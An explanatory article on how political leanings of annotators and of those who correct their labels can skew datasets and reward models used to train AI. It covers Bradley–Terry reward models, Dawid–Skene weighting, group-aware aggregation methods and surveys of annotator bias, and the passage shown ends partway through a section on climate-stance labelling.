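# Political skew in the correction of human labels for AI training

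## How human labels train AI models and how they are corrected

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements, called labels. For example, a person marks a comment as "toxic" or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a model learns to reproduce such judgements. Because people disagree, and some are careless or partisan, developers discard, reweight or rewrite the labels they believe are mistaken or biased. The people who make these decisions also have political leanings, so a correction meant to remove one slant can introduce another, toward the left or the right.

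In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in law or criminology whether the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" was hate speech that a court could punish. Two thought a call for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the timing, the political climate and the wall on the US–Mexico border, and said yes. Korre and colleagues held that both readings could be right, and they preserved the disagreement by grading each text on a four-step scale.

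Many datasets need a single yes or no for each item, so when two people disagree about whether the slogan is hateful, a third has to decide which answer is biased. If the third person regards border enforcement as ordinary policy, the "hateful" answer looks like partisan overreach. To someone who hears the slogan as an attack on Mexicans, "not hateful" looks like an excuse for the labeler's own side. In both cases, the dataset records one answer and doesn't show the disagreement.

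The two people in dispute are annotators, people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge text or model answers. Each judgement they record is a label, and all the annotators whose labels enter one dataset form its annotator pool. The third person is a corrector, who decides which labels to change. A panel, a rule or a model can also be a corrector.

### From labels to a model

The simplest use of labels is to train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as hateful and not hateful. Developers train chatbots with a more complex method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats human preferences as a proxy for one.

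*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A language model writes several answers to one prompt, and an annotator ranks them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The annotator's opinion reaches the finished chatbot only through the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning, lists experts, other AI models and automatic checkers as sources that can now supply preference labels instead of annotators.

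Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $A$ on prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The probability that an answer wins the comparison depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In training, the developer's software adjusts the scores until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. The score stands for whatever the annotators based their choices on. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the formula does not imply that human values really are single numbers.

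Suppose four annotators compare two answers about gun control and three prefer $A$. Taken alone, those labels are best fit by a gap of about 1.1 between the answers' scores, which corresponds to a 75% preference for $A$. If a corrector deletes the dissenting label as biased, or majority voting overrides it, no finite gap fits best, and training pushes the scores apart until other data or the training settings stop it. If the corrector instead keeps the dissenting label and discards the other three, training pushes the scores apart in favor of the other answer.

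Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in practice in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained reward models on two preference datasets and tested them on 500 unseen pairs of answers from each. On one dataset, a model trained on majority votes gave the winning answer an average probability of 0.79 when no annotator had rejected it, and was about as decisive when annotators had preferred different answers. Training on every individual label lowered the average for agreed pairs to 0.67, but the model still did not distinguish them from contested pairs.

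### Forms of correction

Some label correction happens before annotators produce any usable labels. Developers usually screen applicants by their agreement with other annotators and with experts, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels when screening annotators for the model InstructGPT. The researchers' judgement is the standard in such a screen, as it was in earlier work. The team behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave its contractor about 100 of its own comparisons as a guide, while conceding that the task had no unambiguous right answers. Training can serve the same purpose as screening. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets in many languages, the people who wrote the guidelines set the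 standard, and annotators repeated practice rounds of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Developers also check annotators with test questions whose answers are fixed in advance. Many of these only check whether the annotator is reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026), annotators judged whether German comments under political parties' TikTok videos were anti-immigrant, and some items instead told them which buttons to press. One annotator followed only two of three such instructions, fell below the required 80%, and left the project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality checks. An instruction to press a certain button leaves little room for political skew. A "gold" question can introduce it, because it is a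 real item for which the developer already has an answer. If the item is a disputed post about immigration, that answer is an opinion, and annotators who disagree with it are marked wrong.

Hakimi and colleagues also dropped an annotator who had passed the attention checks. When judging whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively, this person agreed with the other annotators barely more than chance would predict (an average of 0.13, where 1 is full agreement). Judging annotators by their agreement with the rest excludes attentive people with unusual views along with inattentive ones. Developers can also drop items because annotators disagree about them. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which used a small group of PhD students as annotators, removed 15% of its samples because the group reached no consensus. Its subject was not politics, but the same rule would remove much of the controversial material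 from a political dataset.

A gentler method keeps all annotators but gives more weight to those a statistical model estimates to be reliable. The model normally bases this estimate on agreement with the rest of the pool, so it favours annotators near the pool's centre. Weighting is one form of aggregation, which combines several labels for an item into one. The simplest form is majority voting. In *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, Balayn and Bozzon (2019) object that using a single "truth" for a subjective property such as toxicity discards valid opinions, repeatedly those of the same minorities. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to meet that objection with a model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, where the right answers were known, the model recovered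 them better than older methods did.

Whether a correction improves labels depends on the standard used to judge them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

In adjudication, a senior reviewer decides the label when annotators disagree. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), two annotators labelled each of 20,000 tweets, and one of two experts settled the 4,478 cases in which they differed. Hostility made up 31.6% of the annotators' labels on those tweets and 35% of the experts' decisions. In 347 cases the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked, most often "criticism" when one had chosen hostility and the other had seen nothing relevant. The expert's decision was treated as correct, but the researchers had defined the categories. Experts also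 agree least with ordinary annotators on the disputed items they are asked to settle. When Hakimi and colleagues had an independent expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the earlier labels, the expert matched the majority on 96.3% of the unanimous comments and 71.8% of the split ones.

Finally, a model can do the relabelling. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline, people first make "gold" labels under a strict protocol. Language models use these as a guide to produce "silver" labels, and two reward models then select further data without more human supervision. The people who made the gold labels set the initial standard, but the models determine how it applies to the rest of the data. Whoever writes the model's instructions also influences the result. Hakimi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 over 25,974 comments. It marked 30.2% as anti-immigrant when asked in a single step, but 21.8%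 when asked separately whether each comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, a difference of about 2,200 labels.

### Four causes of an unusual label

One comment in the German study translates as "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a right-wing German party that campaigns against immigration). All six annotators agreed it referred to immigrants. Four said it portrayed them negatively and two said it did not, so its label by majority vote was anti-immigrant.

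The data record only a yes or a no from each annotator, and the two dissenting labels could have quite different causes. An annotator may have clicked in haste, which is carelessness, or misunderstood the comment or the guidelines, which is a factual mistake. A supporter of the AfD may have been unwilling to see the party's slogans counted as hostile. That would be a motivated label, shaped by what the annotator wants to be true as well as by the item. Or the annotator may believe, on reflection, that a remark about criminals is not a remark about a nationality, which is a difference in values. The four majority labels could have the same kinds of causes. For example, an opponent of the AfD may like to see its supporters marked as hateful, while another annotator may sincerely think that linking a nationality with crime demeans everyone of that nationality.

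Asking annotators to review their labels can help identify some errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four influences on a label: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, momentary slips, and differences in what annotators take the right answer to be. The paper tests this scheme on a dataset whose four annotators explained their labels in writing and, two months later, judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reasoning has probably made a slip. However, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, and political labels raise a harder problem. The paper counts ideological bias among the stable tendencies and treats differing standards separately, but asking again may not distinguish the two, because a biased annotator and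 one applying a different standard would both be likely to repeat the label and defend it.

Detecting motivated labeling requires knowing what the annotator wants. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed having workers label statements on ten controversies, including abortion and capital punishment, as "biased" or "neutral", and then give their own opinions on the topics. Each controversy has two statements on each side. The researchers hypothesized that people call a statement neutral more readily when they agree with it. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) reports that a follow-up by the same group found biased labels from workers with strong opinions.

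A politically motivated label can still be correct, so a corrector who removes motivated labels may remove correct ones. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues re-examined truth ratings that 200 US workers had given to politicians' statements. Workers, especially Republicans, tended to slightly overrate statements that suited their own politics. But workers also rated statements overall as somewhat truer than professional fact-checkers did, so on average they judged the other party's statements more accurately than their own party's. The analysis was exploratory, but the risk of removing correct labels doesn't depend on its findings.

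The share of disagreement that is plain error seems to depend on the task. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of test sentences with strict rules for what counts as hate, language experts reviewed the disputed labels and attributed the vast majority to annotators who had failed to apply the rules. In the open-ended preference data that Zhang and colleagues studied, annotators disagreed on over 30% of pairs, and more than three quarters of those disputes involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Labels can be checked against written rules, but most preference data have none. Because there is no ground truth for the labels, *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, scores each method by the model that results.

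So a corrector usually sees a label, its distance from some reference, and perhaps a sentence of justification. All four causes produce distance. When the reference matches the corrector's own opinion, the corrector can easily mistake a colleague's different label for a politically motivated one. The corrector also doesn't suspect motivated labels from their own side, because those labels are close to the reference.

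### Skew from the pool and skew from the corrector

Political skew is a systematic shift of labels, or of a model's outputs, toward one political side, relative to a stated reference group or standard. It can enter a dataset when annotators label the data and when those labels are corrected. Suppose a representative sample of a country's adults would call 30% of a set of anti-immigration posts hateful, the annotators call 24% hateful, and the figure after correction is 35%. The annotators introduced a skew of 6 points in favour of the people who wrote the posts. The correction then moved the labels 11 points the other way, leaving the finished dataset 5 points above the reference. Comparing only the finished labels with the reference would reveal a modest error but not that the correction overshot. With a different reference, such as the users of one platform, the annotators' skew would change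 but the 11-point correction would not.

Correction is one-sided when it changes labels that favour one political side more often than equally faulty labels that favour the other. A shift in one direction is not enough to show this, because the faulty labels may all have favoured the same side. For example, the experts who adjudicated the East Asian prejudice tweets shifted the total toward hostility by about 150 tweets in 20,000, but those decisions may all have been right.

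In a small pool, keeping or dropping one annotator can noticeably change the average label. One of the six annotators whom Hakimi and colleagues kept marked 36.9% of comments as anti-immigrant, while the other five ranged from 17.5% to 28.4%. On comments about welfare and economic competition, this annotator's rate was 65.2%, and nobody else's exceeded 33%. Dropping this person as an outlier would have lowered the average rate on those comments from about 31% to 25%. The team did not ask annotators about their politics, which it names as a limitation, so it is unknown whether dropping this person would have removed a political skew or added one.

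Outsiders can seldom get even that far with commercial models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that major developers virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's papers on its Gemini models mention gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity as considerations in some data collection, but it found nothing on whether the company filters its preference labels. Separating the annotator pool's skew from the corrector's requires the labels from before correction, and public preference datasets have often included only the labels from after it.

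## What a correction rule has to assume

An outsider who had the labels from before correction could see what a corrector changed, but not whether the changes were right. A label reflects both the annotator's values and the annotator's errors, and the labels alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. Every correction rule therefore depends on an assumption about how to separate the two, which someone has to choose.

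Suppose ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, judge whether posts are toxic. The groups mostly agree, but on some contested posts members of A answer "toxic" 80% of the time and members of B 30% of the time. The groups might be supporters of rival parties, and it doesn't matter here which one leans left.

Assume for now that each post has a true label, and that a share $\theta$ of the contested posts is truly toxic. An annotator who marks a share $b$ of the toxic posts and a share $a$ of the harmless ones as toxic will answer "toxic" at the rate

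$$b\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta).$$

The corrector sees this rate for each group and none of the quantities behind it. Many combinations reproduce the 80% and the 30% exactly, including these:

| Truly toxic share | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | makes no errors | misses 62.5% of the toxic posts |
| 30% | marks 71% of the harmless posts as toxic | makes no errors |
| 55% | marks 56% of the harmless posts as toxic | misses 45% of the toxic posts |

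It is also possible that the contested posts have no single true label, and that each group reports accurately by its own standard.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases, slips and limits. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. According to the theorem, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

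More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An annotator who marks every post in favour of deportation "not toxic" may see nothing toxic in them or may be protecting a party they favour. The labels fit equally well with the absurd explanation that the annotator reliably chooses the label they least want.

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that this does not help. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and the program almost as short, so simplicity does not separate what a person wants from its opposite. Some absurd accounts come close to the minimum length, because a program can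 build them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. A sensible account is probably longer, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts, including why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers seem to sway what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They argue that sensible accounts are longer but do not prove it, and their whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition.

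*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. Someone who only wants predictions can use either theory, but someone correcting labels has to choose between them, because the label should be kept under one account of the annotator and changed under the other.

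People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Some of these are uncontroversial in labelling. Hardly anyone, for example, would defend the labels of an annotator who answers without reading. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people from one culture disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision puzzle. How someone divides another person's behaviour into wants and errors therefore partly reflects their own assumptions. When the corrector and the annotator support different parties, they may not share the assumptions needed to settle the disputed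 labels.

Interviewing the annotators does not get around the theorem, because their answers are also behaviour. An explanation helps only if the corrector makes the further assumption that sincere, considered explanations reveal values.

Standard reward models already rest on such an assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats every departure from an annotator's preferences as random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this sort of inference goes wrong when people repeatedly err in the same direction. For example, if annotators consistently favour answers that flatter their party, the reward model learns that bias as a preference.

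### What outside information adds

The same gap appears in the statistics of labelling, even without a theory of the mind. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) studied what yes-or-no labels reveal about the share of items that are truly positive when annotators' errors may be related in any way. Their annotators were language models, but the mathematics applies equally to people. Without further restrictions, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. For example, annotators might respond to toxic and harmless posts in exactly the same way, in which case their labels carry no information about toxicity. Adding the plausible assumption that toxic posts attract at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones does not narrow the range, because it still allows the two to attract equally many.

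Outside measurements of accuracy do narrow the range. If an annotator marks a share $m$ of all items as positive, catches at least a share $s$ of the true positives, and clears at least a share $c$ of the true negatives, then

$$\frac{m+c-1}{c} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{m}{s},$$

with both limits cut off at 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 model responses that experts had already judged. An older model, GPT-4, marked 56.2% of them toxic. Measured against the experts it caught 79.5% of the toxic responses and cleared 87.1% of the others, which puts the true share between 49.7% and 70.7%. The experts' own figure was 65%.

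The narrower range depends on the experts' standard of toxicity. Suppose a second panel used a stricter definition and found only about 40% of the same responses toxic. Measured against that panel's labels, GPT-4 might correctly identify 95% of the toxic responses and 70% of the non-toxic ones. The formula would then give a range of 37% to 59% from the same GPT-4 labels. If the question has a checkable answer, evidence can show which panel is right. But if the panels disagree about what should count as toxic, choosing between them is a value judgment made by whoever appoints the panel.

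### The Dawid–Skene method

Many developers would rather avoid a panel and estimate reliability from the labels themselves. The standard way to do so comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people compiling patient records made errors when nobody knew the patient's "true" answer. The Dawid–Skene method runs in a loop:

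1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator with those guesses and estimate how often the annotator gives each label when the true label is "toxic" and when it is "not toxic".
3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to the annotators who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the estimated share of toxic items and $\ell_j$ is the label from annotator $j$, then

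$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) \;\propto\; \pi \prod_{j} P(\ell_j \mid \text{toxic}),$$

with a matching expression for "not toxic". In a simplified version, each annotator has a single accuracy $p$ whatever the true label. The rule then amounts to a weighted vote in which each annotator's weight is the log-odds of being right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An annotator with 50% accuracy gets no weight.

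Suppose one annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% marks a post "toxic", two with 60% mark it "not toxic", and toxic and harmless posts are equally common. The first vote multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 9, and the other two each divide them by 1.5. The odds are then 4 to 1, an 80% probability that the post is toxic, although the majority voted "not toxic". Weighting votes by estimated accuracy in this way improves on a majority vote when careless annotators outnumber careful ones.

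*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) sets out conditions under which the labels do determine the error rates in two-label tasks. At least three annotators must give informative labels. Among items with the same true label, one annotator's error must not make another's more likely. Someone must also choose what Hanada and Futami call an orientation, because the model fits the data equally well if every "true" label is swapped for its opposite and each annotator's error rates are changed to match. This ambiguity is the labelling counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed signs. Hanada and Futami resolve it by assuming that a designated annotator is right more often than wrong. A developer who starts from a majority vote in effect makes the same assumption about the majority.

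Some researchers supply the missing information openly. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), a study of how programmers use AI, used two language models as annotators. With only two annotators, the labels alone are generally not enough to determine the error rates. The researchers started the method from 400 labels made by people and had it assume that the annotators were usually right. Anyone who doubts the 400 labels can check them.

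Political disagreement breaks the independence condition. If three annotators with 80% accuracy err independently, a unanimous label of "toxic" raises the odds that the item is toxic by a factor of 64. If they agree only because they share an outlook, their three labels provide no more evidence than one, and the factor should be 4. Dawid–Skene uses 64 in both cases. A large, like-minded group therefore looks more accurate than it is, and its size helps it in both the opening vote and the reliability estimates that follow.

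*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work showing that labels with 95% accuracy can still badly distort a later analysis if the errors are systematically related to what the analysis measures. In a political dataset, for example, the 5% of wrong labels might all favour one side.

### Seven annotators against three

If every label from the ten annotators at the start of the section counts equally, "toxic" makes up 65% of the labels on contested posts (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%). Reweighting the labels to give the political minority as much weight as the majority would lower this to 55%. Relative to that equal mix, recruitment alone raised the figure by 10 points. But a developer might prefer to match the population of a country where 70% of people resemble group A, and then 65% would be the representative figure.

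Now suppose the developer judges group B unreliable and drops it. The average on contested posts rises to 80%.

A weighted vote has a milder effect in the same direction. Suppose contested posts make up 20% of the data, and dissent is spread evenly enough that "toxic" wins the majority vote on every one of them. Suppose also that members of both groups match the majority label 90% of the time on the other 80%. Members of A then agree with the majority label on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% of all posts, and members of B on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

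The log-odds weights are ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 for each member of A and ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 for each member of B. Group B's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{3 \times 1.27}{7 \times 1.99 + 3 \times 1.27} \approx 21\%,$$

down from 30%. The weighted average on contested posts rises to about 69%. A second round of the method would change nothing, because the reweighted vote still favours "toxic" on every contested post and each annotator's agreement stays the same.

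These averages matter when the developer trains on scores or probabilities. A dataset that stores only the winning label records every contested post as toxic from the first majority vote onward.

These numbers don't show whether the reweighting helped, because that depends on why the groups disagree. Suppose the contested posts use a new coded insult that most members of B have never met. Looking up the term would confirm that the posts are abusive, so B is mistaken and the correct figure for contested posts is 100%. Alternatively, the posts might be victims' accounts that quote abuse directed at them, which members of A mark as toxic after a hasty reading. The correct figure is then 0%. Or both groups may understand the posts but differ about how harshly a person may criticise a religion or an immigration policy. Then there is no correct figure, and a developer who wants the groups to count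 equally would aim for 55%.

| Rule | B's share of weight | "Toxic" on contested posts | Error if B is mistaken | Error if A is mistaken | Distance from an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 30% | 65% | 35 points | 65 points | 10 points |
| Log-odds weights | 21% | 69% | 31 points | 69 points | 14 points |
| Drop group B | 0% | 80% | 20 points | 80 points | 25 points |

The labels, agreement rates and weights are the same whether group B is mistaken, group A is mistaken, or the two groups differ in values. The correction makes the labels more accurate if B is mistaken and less accurate if A is. If the groups differ in values, it replaces a balanced view with the larger group's view.

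The size of the shift depends on how much of the data is contested. If contested posts made up half the dataset instead of a fifth, agreement would be 85% for A and 60% for B. Group B's share of the weight would fall to about 9%, and the average for contested posts would rise to about 75%. If agreement were measured only on contested posts, B's would be 30% and its weight would be negative, so a "not toxic" label from a member of B would count as evidence that the post was toxic.

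A correction rule that doesn't refer to politics can push the labels toward either side, depending on which group was easier to hire. If there were eight members of B and two of A, and they labelled as before, "not toxic" would win the majority vote on contested posts. The plain average would be 40%, log-odds weights would lower it to about 37%, and dropping A would lower it to 30%.

### Estimating bias for whole groups

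Dawid–Skene has little data on an annotator who has labelled only a few posts. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, proposed GroupAnno, which supplements those labels with demographic information. It describes each annotator by sensitivity, the chance of marking a truly toxic comment as toxic, and specificity, the chance of marking a harmless one as harmless. The expected value of each measure is the average for all annotators, plus an adjustment for each group the annotator belongs to, plus an individual adjustment. The method starts from a majority vote, then alternates between inferring the true labels and re-estimating the adjustments. In the same process, it trains a classifier and uses its predictions to help infer the labels.

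Three sets of Wikipedia comments motivated the method. On comments that both groups had labelled, native English speakers marked 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women marked 16.4% and men 12.1%. No true labels existed, so the researchers measured each group's accuracy against the majority vote. "Bias" in that analysis therefore means distance from the majority. Native speakers may have caught insults that others missed, or they may have been less tolerant of rudeness, and the method would make the same adjustment in either case.

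Liu and colleagues then tested GroupAnno on simulated data, where the true classes were known. They created points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. Four of 40 simulated annotators, with preset group biases, labeled each point. In one of two tests, GroupAnno correctly classified 92.5% of the points, compared with 71.6% for majority voting and 91.1% for the next-best method, which models individual annotators without their groups. The other test gave similar results. GroupAnno's estimates of the group biases were all within 0.06 of the preset values.

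This is good evidence that the method can undo a known distortion. In the simulation, a program assigned each point a true class and then corrupted the labels at set rates, so there was a correct answer to recover. In a dispute over how harshly people may criticise a religion, nobody has assigned true labels beforehand. GroupAnno would still return a "true" label for every post and a "bias" for every group, with no sign that these were meaningless. The Wikipedia test doesn't show that the method works on such disputes. Because those comments have no true labels either, the researchers treated the majority label as correct and scored the method only on comments where more than 80% of annotators had agreed, which leaves out most of the controversy.

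Keeping two figures per annotator also changes who loses influence. In the earlier example of seven annotators from A and three from B, suppose that contested posts are again a fifth of the data and that half of the uncontested posts are toxic. Measured against the majority labels, both groups have a specificity of 90%, but A's sensitivity is 87% and B's is 70%. A "toxic" label multiplies the odds of toxicity by 8.7 if it comes from a member of A and by 7 if it comes from a member of B. A "not toxic" label divides the odds by 6.75 if it comes from A, but by only 3 if it comes from B. The discount therefore falls mainly on B's "not toxic" labels, which B gives more often than A does. A newly hired member of B would start with much of this discount before labelling any posts, because the method sets its starting estimate by group.

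### One truth, or one for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens built NUTMEG on the opposite assumption, that every group has its own correct label for each item. Their simulation had 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group, and 500 items that each received five labels. On some items the two groups held different true opinions. As the share of such items grew, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods still recovered the majority's opinion but recovered less and less of the minority's. Ivey and colleagues warn that these older methods can lead a developer to mistake good annotators who disagree for bad ones.

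NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions, although small groups need far more labels. A minority that made up 30% of the pool needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy, while one that made up 10% needed more than 15. This result has the same limit as GroupAnno's. Liu and colleagues simulated data with a single truth, Ivey and colleagues simulated data with a separate truth for each group, and in each case the method that shared the simulation's assumption did best. The experiments therefore do not show whether a given set of political labels reflects one truth or a different one for each group.

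NUTMEG also assumes that attentive members of a group all agree. It therefore has to count a conservative who disagrees with other conservatives, or a progressive who disagrees with other progressives, as careless. As a result, the method protects the views of minority groups that the developer has named but discounts minority views within any named group.

Researchers disagree about which assumption should be the default. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexism in Arabic, cites a finding that when people judge whether one sentence follows from another, their disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. This is evidence against random slips as the cause, but disagreement would also persist if a whole group shared a misunderstanding.

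*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political perspectives, treats disagreement that follows partisanship, race or gender as a genuine difference in evaluation. GroupAnno treats the same statistical pattern as bias. Treating it as a difference in evaluation preserves the labels of members of B whose values differ from A's. It also preserves the labels of members who missed the coded insult, and of anyone in either group who labels to help a party. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that many labels contain both resolvable and irreducible disagreement, so a rule based on demographic pattern alone will misclassify some of them.

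*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) leaves researchers to judge whether disagreement among labelers in a given task is mostly noise or mostly signal. Few people would dispute that judgement for arithmetic or spelling, but for a task such as marking posts about abortion as hateful, the researchers' politics may influence it. The judgement also determines much of the outcome of such a task before any labels are collected.

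Developers can instead fix each group's share of the influence in advance, or limit how far a combined label may depart from any group's view. Either rule would stop the drift from 65% to 69% in the example. But someone still has to choose the groups and their shares, and treating groups equally doesn't distinguish members who are mistaken from members who hold different values. If two of B's three members have never come across the coded insult, and the third knows it well and considers it fair comment, any single weight for the whole group will be wrong for at least one of them.

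## Surveys and experiments on the people who judge text and bias

Groups A and B and the 50-point gap between their labels were hypothetical. Real annotators with different politics also label differently, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. It can be large when people rate how racist a post is and is usually small when they report what a sentence means.

### Rating racism and dialect

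Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, recruited 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of these, 59% were liberal and 29% conservative, and 85% were white and 13% Black. All rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, including "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" Five others were in the dialect African American English and had no racist content. The last five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group of people.

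More conservative annotators tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive. The correlation was −0.44 for racism and −0.37 for offensiveness, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one quantity falls in exact step as the other rises. Squaring the first figure shows that political leaning predicted about 19% of the variation in racism ratings. On average, neither white nor Black annotators considered the posts harmless, rating their offensiveness 3.59 and 3.85 out of 5 respectively.

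To imitate ordinary dataset work, Sap and colleagues also had 173 people label 571 posts from existing datasets. This pool was 54% liberal and 30% conservative. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators judged each post. Their attitudes to race and hate speech again predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts, but the researchers list no significant or nearly significant association between political leaning and those ratings. The correlation of −0.44 came from five hand-picked posts, so it may be weaker in a typical dataset.

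The pattern reversed for posts in African American English, which conservative annotators tended to rate as more toxic than liberal annotators did. Conservatives also objected more to swearing. A general reluctance to call things offensive cannot explain these results, because it would have lowered conservatives' ratings for all three kinds of post.

The strongest predictor of low racism ratings, ahead of politics, was a scale that Sap and colleagues named "racist beliefs", with a correlation of −0.57. They took its questions from the Modern Racism Scale, a psychological questionnaire from 1986. They describe it as covering beliefs that deny racial inequality or express resentment towards racial minorities.

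The scale's name matters because it implies which labels are wrong. The paper's numbers would be the same if the researchers had called the scale "denial of racial inequality". But a developer who reads that people with racist beliefs under-rate racism will probably want to discard their labels, while one who reads that people who doubt racial inequality give lower ratings might see them as a political minority that the dataset ought to include.

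The name is defensible, because someone who resents a minority is likely to judge hostility towards it poorly, and the researchers state openly what the scale measures. But the scale and the posts overlap. One of the five posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the views the scale measures. Annotators who score highly probably agree with that post, and few people, whatever their politics, consider their own opinions racist. To that extent, the correlation arises because the questionnaire and the rating measure the same disagreement.

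Sap and colleagues use "bias" both for any variation between annotators and for harms such as overlooking anti-Black content. The second use assumes that somebody already knows the right rating. That assumption is easy to accept for the dialect posts. In one, the writer complains that "the enemy" always creeps up when things are going well, and it is hard to see what an annotator could find toxic in it apart from the dialect. But the right rating for the post about white history month is part of what liberals and conservatives disagree about.

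None of the 15 posts attacked white people, Christians or conservatives. The design could therefore detect conservatives under-rating hostility towards a group, but not liberals doing the same. Pairs of posts that differed only in the group attacked would have tested both.

### Reporting what a sentence means

In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) asked 398 annotators whether statements from American news articles agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral about the claim that climate change is a serious concern. Eight annotators labelled each of the 2,050 statements.

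Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to answer "agree", and less likely to answer "disagree". If non-Republicans chose "agree" for 38% of statements, the share with that label in the finished dataset, Republicans would choose it for about 40%. Democrats showed the opposite tendency, though the difference shrank once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Women were 1.04 times as likely as other annotators to answer "agree".

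Luo and colleagues predicted that Republicans, who are more often sceptical about climate change, would see more alarm in these statements, because a sceptic will more readily hear exaggeration. Some statements can also be read in several ways. Annotators used all three labels for "The global warming debate is over", which could come from a campaigner or from someone tired of campaigners.

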